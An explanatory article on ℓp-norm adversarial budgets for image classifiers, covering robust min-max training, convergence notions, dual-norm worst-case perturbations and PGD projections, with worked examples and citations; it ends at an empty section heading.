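# Convergence guarantees for robust learning under ℓp-bounded attacks, and how the norm changes the attack

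## What is an ℓp adversarial budget, and what does it mean for robust learning to converge?

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Robust learning trains models to withstand such alterations. The usual approach fixes a limit on how far an adversary may move each input, then trains the model on the worst input within that limit. Researchers mostly express the limit as a bound on an ℓp norm, one of a family of ways to measure the size of a vector. They also prove theorems about whether training "converges", a word that covers several different events.

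The standard example uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network that classified 95.2% of the unaltered test images correctly. When an attack could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 3.5%. Training the same architecture on attacked images raised accuracy under the same attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%. Later work has raised accuracy under attack considerably, and in April 2026 the best entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, scored 73.71%. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

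### Norms, balls and radii

An image enters the classifier as a vector x with d coordinates. For CIFAR-10, d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and experimenters usually rescale each coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. The adversary adds a second vector, δ, and the ℓp norm measures how large it is:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p) for 1 ≤ p < ∞, and ‖δ‖_∞ = max_i |δ_i|.

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. The adversarial budget is the set of all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. This set is a ball of radius ε in the ℓp norm, although it is round only when p = 2.

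In two dimensions, the ℓ2 budget is a disc of radius ε. The ℓ1 budget is a diamond with corners at distance ε along each axis, so an adversary who changes one coordinate by the full ε cannot change the other. The ℓ∞ budget is an upright square with corners at (±ε, ±ε), so the adversary can change both coordinates by the full ε. At equal ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. The gap widens with dimension. In d dimensions, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies at Euclidean distance ε√d from the centre, which is about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image.

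For this reason experimenters choose a different ε for each norm. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the customary CIFAR-10 values as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) still lists its CIFAR-10 models under the first two radii. It has no ℓ1 category, so the value of 12 rests on common use in papers, including *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026).

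| Attack norm | Radius ε | Largest change to one coordinate | Change per coordinate if spread evenly over all 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 | 1 (the full range) | about 1/255 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2.3/255 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

None of these budgets contains another. The ℓ2 budget allows a change in one colour value about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, yet a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The radii are also conventions. *S2O* (2026) keeps an ℓ1 radius of 12 but combines it once with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and once with 8/255 and 1.5. A robust accuracy therefore means little without its radius, and a lower score under one norm does not show that the norm is intrinsically harder.

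An altered image must also keep every coordinate between 0 and 1, so the effective budget is the part of the ball that satisfies this constraint. Croce and Hein point out that the constraint matters most for ℓ1, where a radius of 12 far exceeds the range of any coordinate.

### Training against the worst change

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, (x_i, y_i) for the i-th of N training examples with its label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Robust training seeks the θ that minimises

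R(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖_p ≤ ε of L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i).

R is the robust loss, and any θ that minimises it is a robust optimum. The adversary's problem is the maximum inside the sum, called the inner maximisation, and the search over θ is the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues made this min-max formulation the field's common starting point, and they trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) had already given the version with a sum over training examples in *Understanding Adversarial Training*.

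If the worst-case loss is small, the loss is small under every attack in the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Suppose L is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the worst-case loss on an example is below ln 2, about 0.69, the model assigns the correct label a probability above one half at every allowed input, so no allowed change can make it misclassify the example.

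Adversarial training tries to reach a robust optimum by alternating between attacking the model and updating its parameters θ. For each example in a small batch, the attack holds θ fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to compute a change δ_i that raises the loss. Training then takes one step in θ that lowers the loss on the altered inputs, keeping their original labels, and moves to the next batch. In the algorithm of Shaham and colleagues, the attack is a single step, so each batch takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step descends on the negative of the loss, which raises the loss, and then returns the change to the budget.

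### Some vocabulary from optimisation

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with θ². It is concave if the line never runs above the graph, as with −δ². A min-max problem is convex-concave if its objective is convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's. An example is θ² − δ², where the minimiser controls θ and the maximiser controls δ. Its saddle point is (0, 0), where each player does worse by changing only their own variable.

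A stationary point is one where first-order information, meaning slopes, shows no improving direction. It need not be a minimum. For example, 0 is a stationary point of θ³, although the function takes lower values just to the left. For a convex function, every stationary point is a global minimum. A convex function can still have kinks where the slope is undefined, as |w| does at 0. A subgradient replaces the slope at such a point. It is the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never rises above it, so the subgradients of |w| at 0 are all the numbers from −1 to 1.

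The robust training problem need not have a saddle point, so its common name, "saddle-point problem", is a little misleading. Suppose the learner chooses θ to minimise (θ − δ)² and the adversary chooses δ to maximise it, with both variables between −1 and 1. If the learner moves first, its best choice is θ = 0, which limits the loss to 1, and the adversary then chooses δ = 1 or δ = −1. But if δ were fixed at 1, the learner would do better with θ = 1, so the solution depends on who moves first. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) therefore treats adversarial training as a sequential game in which the learner commits to θ and the adversary responds. The solution is a global minimax point, which consists of the learner's best commitment and a best response to it. Such a point exists under the paper's assumptions, but it need not be unique.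 In the example, (θ, δ) = (0, 1) and (0, −1) are both global minimax points.

### The dual norm

Each exponent p has a dual exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the attack norms p = 1, 2 and ∞ pair with q = ∞, 2 and 1. The dual norm ‖w‖_q is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ 1. For w = (3, 4) and ε = 1, an ℓ∞ adversary can shift the score w·x by up to 7 by changing both coordinates. An ℓ2 adversary can shift it by up to 5. An ℓ1 adversary can shift it by up to 4, by changing only the second coordinate.

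This matters because a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. With labels y = ±1, the worst change in the budget lowers the signed score y(w·x) by exactly ε‖w‖_q. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the identity to remove the inner maximum from logistic regression under ℓ∞ attack, where the loss on one example becomes

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖_1)).

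For other attack norms, ‖w‖_q replaces ‖w‖_1. The expression is convex in w, but under ℓ∞ it has kinks wherever a weight passes through zero, so the analysis uses subgradients. By the same identity, the robust margin of a weight vector of length 1 is the smallest value of y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖_q over the training examples. If some w has a positive robust margin, the data are robustly separable, meaning that one linear classifier gets every example right under every allowed change.

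### Four things that "converge"

Some results concern whether an attack, with θ fixed, finds a change whose loss approaches the true inner maximum. The dual norm gives this maximum exactly for a linear model. In a deep network, the inner problem is not concave, and an attack can stop short of the worst case.

Other results bound the gap between the robust loss R(θ_t) after t updates and the lowest value R can approach. On robustly separable data that value is 0, and no finite w attains it because scaling up a separating w always lowers the loss. The weights then grow without bound, so a separate question is whether the direction w_t/‖w_t‖_2 converges, and to what limit. In most theorems of this kind, the limit is the direction with the largest robust margin.

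For deep networks, the usual target is weaker still, requiring only that the gradient of the robust loss be small. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), which studies a related min-max problem, uses the standard definition, in which a point is approximately stationary when the gradient of the max-function has norm below a chosen tolerance.

A dataset with two points, which Feng and Paudice use for another purpose, shows that some of these claims can hold without others. Both points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), have the label +1, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4. The direction with the largest robust margin is (1, 0). If the weights are (s, s), the worst-case scores are s/4 and s/2. As s grows, the robust loss and its gradient both approach zero, but the direction stays 45 degrees away from the best one. The weights w = (1, 0) have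 the best direction, but at length 1 their robust loss is still about 0.58. The adversary's problem has an exact solution for every w, so having that solution doesn't show how far training has progressed.

Direction and loss can also converge at different rates. Feng and Paudice prove that for every constant step size, on robustly separable data under ℓ∞ attack, gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction with an error of order ln ln t / ln t, a ratio that is still 0.19 after a million steps. The loss falls roughly like 1/t on any single dataset, but the constant depends on the data. No such bound holds for all datasets at once, because for every ε and every number of steps T, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps remains above its infimum by an amount that depends only on ε. Beyond linear models, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*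 (2026) derives a rate of only 1/ln t for convergence to the best robust margin in the networks it analyses.

For a neural network, a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. If all of these units output zero on every allowed input, the network gives every image the same answer. Once its output biases are fitted to the class frequencies, the gradient is zero even though the classifier is useless. The gradient can also stay large near a minimum if the loss has a kink there. For example, |w| has slope 1 or −1 arbitrarily close to its minimum, and the ℓ1 term in the robust loss above behaves the same way.

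The confusion that matters most in practice is between the loss under a particular attack and the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against FGSM, an attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. The network reached 95.1% accuracy on FGSM examples but 0.0% against PGD with the same budget. Training had made it robust to FGSM but not to the worst-case perturbations that FGSM was meant to approximate. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) explains that such failures can occur because an inner solution far from optimal can make the update of θ point in a misleading direction.

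Even a classifier that exactly minimizes R may be poor, because the minimum of R can be high. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted one fixed class for every input, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from unaltered images.

### Training data and new data

All four claims concern the N training examples. Someone who deploys a classifier cares about the expected worst-case loss over the distribution that produces the images it will see. Mądry and colleagues wrote their objective as this expectation, but a training program can only compute the average over the training examples. A proof that R(θ_t) approaches its minimum does not bound the difference between that average and the expectation.

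Optimisation experiments can have little to do with robustness in the second sense. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) includes a robust training problem on 20 images of handwritten digits, each with ten fixed candidate versions, where the adversary can only choose how to weight the ten. The paper states that the experiment measures optimisation efficiency on that fixed problem, not test accuracy or robustness to unrestricted changes.

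Robust error on new images depends on the data, which the optimiser does not control. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with attacks in all three norms, in which robust test error fell with more training examples and a stronger signal relative to the noise in the images.

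## How does the choice of norm change the worst-case perturbation?

The dual norm measures how far an adversary can lower a linear classifier's score, but it doesn't identify which coordinates the adversary has to alter. Those coordinates depend heavily on p. One formula gives the exact worst-case perturbation of a linear classifier for every p. It also approximates the worst case for neural networks, because any smooth loss is nearly linear in the input over a small enough budget.

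Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, evaluated at x. By Taylor's theorem, L(x + δ) equals L(x) + g·δ plus an error of order ε². If we ignore that error, the inner maximisation reduces to maximising g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

### Deriving the formula

Hölder's inequality bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their norms, provided the two exponents are dual. Applied to g and δ, it gives

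g·δ ≤ Σ_i |g_i||δ_i| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖g‖_q.

No allowed change can therefore gain more than ε‖g‖_q. To gain exactly that much, δ must turn all three inequalities into equalities. The first requires each δ_i to have the same sign as g_i wherever g_i is not zero. The last requires δ to use the whole budget. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the middle one requires |δ_i|^p to be proportional to |g_i|^q, which makes |δ_i| proportional to |g_i|^(q/p). Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the exponent q/p equals q − 1. Scaling the result to size ε gives

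δ_i = ε sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

This δ fits the budget. Because p(q − 1) = q, the p-th powers of the numerators |g_i|^(q−1) sum to ‖g‖_q^q, which is also the p-th power of the denominator, so ‖δ‖_p = ε. The gain is ε Σ|g_i|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), which equals ε‖g‖_q.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) gave this formula for one-step attacks in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, writing the exponent as 1/(p − 1), which equals q − 1. Optimisation researchers use the same construction for other purposes. For example, *Faster Rates for the Frank-Wolfe Method over Strongly-Convex Sets* (2014) contains a version for minimising a linear function over a family of matrix norms.

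The exponent q − 1 determines how much coordinates with small slopes change relative to those with steep ones. At p = 2 it equals 1, so the worst change points along the gradient. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0, and the change in every coordinate with a non-zero slope approaches the full ε, which is the FGSM step. At p = 32 the exponent is 1/31, and a coordinate with a thousandth of the steepest slope still changes 80% as much as the steepest coordinate. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the change concentrates on the coordinate with the steepest slope. At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100, and a coordinate whose slope is 5% below the steepest changes only 0.6% as much.

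The table applies the formula to g = (4, −3, 1) with ε = 1.

| p | q | Worst change δ | Gain g·δ | Euclidean length of δ | Gain per unit of Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | (0.785, −0.442, 0.049) | 4.51 | 0.90 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.784, −0.588, 0.196) | 5.10 | 1 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | (0.826, −0.715, 0.413) | 5.86 | 1.17 | 5.02 |
| ∞ | 1 | (1, −1, 1) | 8 | 1.73 | 4.62 |

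The third slope is a quarter of the first, so the third change is (1/4)^(q−1) of the first, which is a sixteenth at p = 1.5, a quarter at p = 2 and a half at p = 3. The gain doubles between p = 1 and p = ∞, but much of the increase comes from the perturbation being longer. The gradient direction always gives the largest gain per unit of Euclidean length, and the changes for p = 1.5 and p = 3 give nearly as much.

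These shapes are distinctive enough to help identify the norm an attacker used. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (*Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, 2022) developed a method that infers both the original image and the attack's norm (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) from an altered image. They tested it on pictures of digits and faces.

### When there is only one worst change

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, a non-zero gradient has exactly one worst change, because the equality conditions fix the sign and size of every coordinate. The shape of the ℓp ball also shows this. Suppose two changes both had the largest gain. Their midpoint would have the same gain but an ℓp norm below ε, because the ball has no flat faces. The adversary could then scale the midpoint up to norm ε and gain more, which contradicts the assumption.

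At p = 1, the worst-case perturbation is not unique if coordinates tie for the steepest slope. If g = (4, −4, 1) and ε = 1, the changes (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0) both gain 4, and so does every mixture (t, −(1 − t), 0) with t between 0 and 1. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) rule out ties in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* by assuming that a single coordinate has the steepest slope. At p = ∞, the perturbation is not unique if any slope is zero. If g = (4, −3, 0), the third coordinate can change by any amount from −1 to 1 without affecting the gain. Lyu and colleagues set sign(0) to 0, which leaves such a coordinate unchanged. If g is zero everywhere, every allowed change gives the same gain in the linear problem, whatever the value of p.

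Exact ties may be rare, but the worst-case perturbation is also unstable near them. When the gradient moves from (4.01, −4, 1) to (4, −4.01, 1), the ℓ1 adversary shifts its whole budget from the first coordinate to the second. Under ℓ∞, when a gradient entry passes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the perturbation in that coordinate flips from +ε to −ε. For intermediate p, the perturbation jumps only where the whole gradient vanishes, but *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) describes a weaker instability for p above 2. The exponent q − 1 is then below 1, so |g_i|^(q−1) rises infinitely steeply from zero, and a tiny change in a gradient entry near zero can cause a much larger change in the perturbation.

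Uniqueness also affects the outer minimisation. Danskin's theorem, which *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses in its analysis, implies that the worst-case loss is differentiable in the model's parameters when the worst change is unique. This explains the kinks in the robust loss of a linear classifier. The slope of ‖w‖_q with respect to w_i is the i-th coordinate of the change that maximises w·δ at ε = 1. Under ℓ∞ attack, the kinks occur where a weight is zero, because every allowed change to that coordinate then gives the same loss. Under ℓ1 attack, ‖w‖_∞ has a kink where two weights tie for the largest absolute value. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the only kink is at w = 0.

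### The same ε in different norms

At equal ε the budget grows with p, and the dimension determines by how much. For exponents a < b and any vector v with d coordinates,

‖v‖_a ≤ d^(1/a − 1/b) ‖v‖_b.

*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) proves this by applying Hölder's inequality to powers of |v_i| and a vector of ones. The two sides are equal when all coordinates have the same absolute value. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 therefore gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, which is eight times the usual ℓ1 radius. An FGSM step produces a perturbation of this kind whenever no component of the loss gradient is zero and every pixel can change by the full amount without leaving its valid range.

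For p ≥ 2, a perturbation in the ℓp ball of radius ε can have Euclidean length up to ε d^(1/2 − 1/p), as Mehouachi and Jabari note. On CIFAR-10 this maximum is about 7.4ε for p = 4 and 43ε for p = 32, which is close to the 55ε for ℓ∞. On ImageNet, where d is around 150,000, the ℓ∞ maximum is about 390ε. For p ≤ 2 the maximum is ε in any dimension, which a perturbation can reach by changing a single coordinate. A fixed ℓ∞ radius therefore allows longer perturbations as images gain pixels, although the largest change to any one pixel stays the same.

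No fixed ratio between radii makes attacks under two different norms equally harmful for every input, because the linear gain depends on how evenly the gradient g is spread over the coordinates. Mehouachi and Jabari measure this spread with (‖g‖_1/‖g‖_2)², which they adapt from the participation ratio of quantum mechanics. This effective number of coordinates equals 1 if only one entry of g is non-zero and d if all entries have the same size. For g = (4, −3, 1) it is 64/26, or about 2.5.

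At equal ε, the ratio of the ℓ∞ gain to the ℓ2 gain is the square root of the effective number of coordinates. At the customary CIFAR-10 radii, the two gains are equal when this number is about 254, the square of 0.5 ÷ (8/255). Under the linear approximation, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the ℓ∞ budget becomes more damaging relative to the ℓ2 budget as the gradient spreads more evenly across coordinates. If all 3,072 slopes have size 1, the gains are 12 under ℓ1, about 28 under ℓ2 and about 96 under ℓ∞. If a single slope has size 1 and the others are zero, the order reverses, with gains of up to 1 under ℓ1 (the full range of the pixel value), at most 0.5 under ℓ2 and about 0.03 under ℓ∞.

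The effective number of coordinates also determines the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, whose cosine is ‖g‖_1/(‖g‖_2 √d). The angle is 25 degrees in the three-coordinate example. For a CIFAR-10 image, it can range from 0 degrees, when all slopes have the same size, to 89 degrees, when nearly all of the gradient is in one coordinate.

Tran and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at the customary radii, with 8/255 rounded to 0.03, and reported the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that is higher when the mean squared change is smaller. The averages for PGD were 31.6 for ℓ1, 40.9 for ℓ2 and 31.2 for ℓ∞. For pixel values between 0 and 1, these correspond to Euclidean lengths of roughly 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes were therefore similar in length, about three times as long as the ℓ2 changes. They did not necessarily look alike, since the ℓ1 attacks left scattered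 pixels of the wrong colour that Tran and colleagues found easy to see.

### Keeping pixels within their range

At the usual ℓ1 radius, the formula changes a single colour value by 12, which is more than the pixel range allows, so the adversary has to make most of the change in other colour values. Croce and Hein solve the linear problem with the pixel range as an added constraint.

In the direction that raises the loss, coordinate i can move by at most 1 − x_i if g_i is positive and x_i if it is negative. Each unit of movement gains |g_i| and uses one unit of the ℓ1 budget. The best strategy is therefore to take the coordinates in decreasing order of |g_i| and push each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. The last coordinate that changes usually moves only part of the way.

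Suppose g = (4, −3, 1), the ℓ1 budget is ε = 1, and the pixel values are (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and must stay in [0, 1]. The first coordinate can rise by 0.4 and the second can fall by 0.3. This leaves 0.3 of the budget for the third, so the worst change is (0.4, −0.3, 0.3), with a gain of 2.8. Ignoring the range gives (1, 0, 0), and clipping the pixel at 1 then reduces this to (0.4, 0, 0), with a gain of 1.6.

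Croce and Hein also calculate how many coordinates the ℓ1 step changes on average when pixel values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each coordinate can then move by one half on average before it reaches the edge of that range, so a budget of ε should be enough to change about 2ε coordinates. They prove that the average is at least (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊3ε⌋ is 3ε rounded down, and find numerically that it exceeds 2ε for reasonable radii. With ε = 12, the bound is 18.5 and the average is above 24. The step is still very sparse, since 24 coordinates are less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Real pixel values are not uniform, but they observed that the updates in the final stages of their iterative attack also changed about 2ε coordinates on average.

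*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko et al., 2022) extended the solution to every p above 1. Each coordinate changes by an amount proportional to |g_i|^(q−1) or by all of its available room, whichever is smaller, and the constant of proportionality rises until the budget is used up. Clipping afterwards loses most when p is close to 1, because the unconstrained solution then changes a few coordinates by far more than their available room. Under ℓ∞, clipping loses nothing, because each coordinate has its own limit and budget left unused in one cannot be used in another.

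### Sparsity and smoothness between p = 1 and p = 2

When the gradient g is fixed and pixel limits don't affect the perturbation, raising p can only spread the worst-case change more evenly. But an attack on a neural network takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) measured how the finished perturbations depend on p, for values from 1 to 2 in increments of 0.05.

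They used nine image classifiers: five convolutional networks (three ResNets and two VGGs) and four transformers (two ViTs and two Swin models). The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers102 (photographs of flowers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They attacked each model after ordinary training and again after adversarial training in which 75% of each batch was attacked images, with p drawn at random between 1 and 2 for each.

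To compare norms fairly, they matched the attacks by their effect on accuracy rather than converting one radius into another. For every combination of model, dataset and p, they chose the ε at which the attack cut accuracy to one third of its clean value, so a model that scored 90% on unaltered images would score 30% under every attack.

Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is high when a few pixels account for most of the change, and the Hoyer measure, which rescales the ratio ‖δ‖_1/‖δ‖_2 to equal 1 when only one coordinate changes and 0 when all change equally. For the perturbations in the three-coordinate example, the Hoyer measure is 1, 0.43, 0.22, 0.08 and 0 at p = 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and ∞. They also devised three measures of smoothness, each based on how little a perturbation differs from a simplified version of itself, produced by Gaussian blurring, by removing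 high frequencies, or by estimating each pixel from its neighbours and the local slopes. They then rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and selected the p at which the lowest of the five scores was highest.

The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity usually lay between p = 1.3 and p = 1.5. Smoothness rose with p but levelled off at about 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best values clustered around 1.3 for the convolutional networks and varied more for the transformers, where they were mostly between 1.4 and 1.5. The smaller Swin model's optimum averaged 1.3 after ordinary training and 1.7 after adversarial training. On adversarially trained models, attacks with p close to 1 had to alter almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training protects especially well against sparse changes.

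Both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3, which conflicts with the simple formula, and on the adversarially trained models this peak was their highest point. Duhme and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to a change of algorithm. They used Croce and Hein's attack at p = 1 and the Frank-Wolfe attack of Boreiko and colleagues for larger p, starting at 1.01 because smaller values were numerically unstable. For most models, the attack at p = 1 altered more pixels than the one at 1.01. But the switch cannot explain why sparsity rises between 1.01 and 1.3, since the algorithm is the same over that range. The Frank-Wolfe attack's averaging of its steps probably contributes, because very sparse steps on different pixels can add up to a perturbation that alters many of them.

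The optimum of 1.3 to 1.5 also depends on the scoring rule, which rescales each measure to its own range, so a small variation in one counts as much as a large variation in another. The experiment shows that p changes the structure of equally effective attacks, but it does not show that people find those attacks harder to notice.

Boreiko and colleagues asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge image changes made under different norms, although these changes were larger and deliberately visible. They altered ImageNet photographs until a robust classifier became confident of a chosen class, using p = 1, 1.5 and 2, and showed participants the results for 94 images. Participants judged the images realistic in 23.5% of cases for p = 1, 38.2% for p = 1.5 and 33.8% for p = 2. They called the changes subtle yet understandable in 34.7%, 49.1% and 41.5% of cases. They saw meaningful features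 of the new class about equally often for p = 1.5 (63.1%) and p = 2 (64.0%). Overall, p = 1.5 did best on two of the three questions, by a much wider margin over p = 1 than over p = 2.

### The error of the linear approximation

*Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) proves that the one-step changes for p = 2 and p = ∞ attain the maximum loss up to an error of order ε². The proof uses only Taylor's theorem and the dual norm, so it works for any p. To the same accuracy, the worst-case loss on an example is L(x) + ε‖g‖_q. Training against a small ℓp budget therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on ‖g‖_q, the dual norm of the input gradient. Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2 because the penalty for p = 1 acts on only one component of the gradient and the penalty for p = ∞ treats directions unequally.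 These reasons support p = 2 as a regulariser, but they have no bearing on which changes a real adversary can make.

The constant hidden in "order ε²" depends on the norm and the dimension. Suppose the curvature of the loss has size at most Λ in every direction and throughout the budget. Taylor's theorem then limits the error of the linear approximation for a change δ to Λ‖δ‖_2²/2. This error may lower the loss at the one-step change and raise it at the true worst one, so the loss at the one-step change can fall short of the maximum by up to Λ times the square of the largest Euclidean length of any change in the budget. At the customary CIFAR-10 radii, that square is 0.25 for ℓ2 and about 3 for ℓ∞. For ℓ1 it can reach 12, because no coordinate can change by more than 1. With the same Λ, the guarantee is thus about 12 times weaker for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2, and up to 48 times weaker for ℓ1. The actual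 shortfall may be far smaller than these upper limits.

The first-order formula can miss the worst-case perturbation when the loss is curved. For example, if the loss changes by δ − 10δ² along a single coordinate, its slope at zero is positive, so the formula selects δ = ε. This is the true maximum for ε up to 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the step leaves the loss unchanged, although δ = 0.05 would have raised it by 0.025. At ε = 0.2, the step lowers the loss by 0.2.

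Thaker and colleagues explain that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear, apart from a constant, within each one. Inside a region, the only curvature comes from the loss function applied to the network's outputs. If the perturbation budget extends into another region, the gradient can jump at the boundary, and the Taylor bound no longer applies.

For some models, the linear calculation is exact. If the loss depends on the input only through one score w·x, the adversary can only shift that score, by up to ε‖w‖_q in either direction. A convex loss reaches its maximum at one end of this range, so the worst-case value of the squared error (w·x − y)² is (|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖_q)². *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a model that compresses each input to a single score and reconstructs the input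 from it. With several outputs, the problem no longer reduces to shifting one score, and Lyu and colleagues found no simple exact solution even for linear regression.

In a deep network, the change δ* that maximises the loss over the budget still has exactly the form given by the formula, but with g evaluated at x + δ* instead of at x. This holds for p strictly between 1 and ∞ when the gradient at x + δ* is not zero. Mehouachi and Jabari express this as a fixed-point equation for p ≥ 2, and one iteration from δ = 0 reproduces the one-step attack. The worst change therefore keeps the characteristic shape for its norm even when the loss is strongly curved. Having this form is necessary but not sufficient for being the worst change, since a change that is only a local maximum can also have it.

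## Do attack algorithms find the worst-case perturbation?

For a linear classifier, one step of the formula gives the exact worst-case perturbation. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Every perturbation they return lies within the budget, so its loss is a lower bound on the inner maximum. It is much harder to tell how far below the maximum that loss is.

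### PGD for each norm

PGD starts at the unaltered input, or at a random point in the budget, and repeats two operations. It first moves from the current change δ to u = δ + αs, where α is the step size and s is the vector of ℓp norm 1 that most increases the linearised loss. It then projects u, replacing it with the nearest allowed change in Euclidean distance.

The formula in the previous section gives the direction s, which is sign(g) for ℓ∞ and g/‖g‖_2 for ℓ2, where g is the gradient at the current input. For ℓ1, s changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope, which is slow when an image has 3,072 coordinates. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack that Croce and Hein used for comparison, therefore moves the 1% of coordinates with the steepest slopes by equal amounts.

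Projection onto the ℓ∞ ball clips each coordinate of u to [−ε, ε]. For ℓ2, PGD multiplies u by ε/‖u‖_2 if u is longer than ε. For ℓ1, it subtracts the same amount λ from every |u_i|, keeps the signs, and sets to zero any coordinate that would pass zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. PGD chooses λ so that the resulting absolute values sum to ε, and can find it in O(d log d) time by sorting the |u_i|.

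For other values of p, the conditions for the nearest point v say that each v_i has the sign of u_i and satisfies

|v_i| + μ|v_i|^(p−1) = |u_i|

for one number μ shared by all coordinates. The left side rises with |v_i|, so each μ gives exactly one v, and a larger μ gives a smaller one. A one-dimensional root search, such as repeated halving of an interval, then finds the μ at which ‖v‖_p = ε. The table shows the projection of u = (1.2, −0.8, 0.3) onto balls of radius 1.

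| p | Projection of u |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, −0.30, 0) |
| 1.5 | (0.75, −0.45, 0.12) |
| 2 | (0.81, −0.54, 0.20) |
| 3 | (0.89, −0.64, 0.27) |
| ∞ | (1, −0.80, 0.30) |

Projection shrinks small coordinates by a larger fraction than large ones when p < 2, and the reverse when p > 2. Liang and colleagues observe that most other norms have no analytical projection formula and conclude that existing PGD methods do not apply to them. For ℓp norms, however, the root search can compute the projection, so the missing formula is more an inconvenience than a barrier.

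The same search can handle pixel limits, because the exact projection caps each |v_i| at how far that pixel can move before reaching its limit. Croce and Hein prove that for ℓ1 this still takes time of order d log d. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ball first and clipped the pixels afterwards, which wastes budget. For the same u with pixel values (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and ε = 1, projecting and then clipping gives (0.4, −0.3, 0), which uses only 0.7 of the budget. The exact projection is (0.4, −0.3, 0.3), which uses all of it. Croce and Hein show that an attack that projects and then clips cannot reach part of the allowed set.

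### Sign steps are not gradient steps

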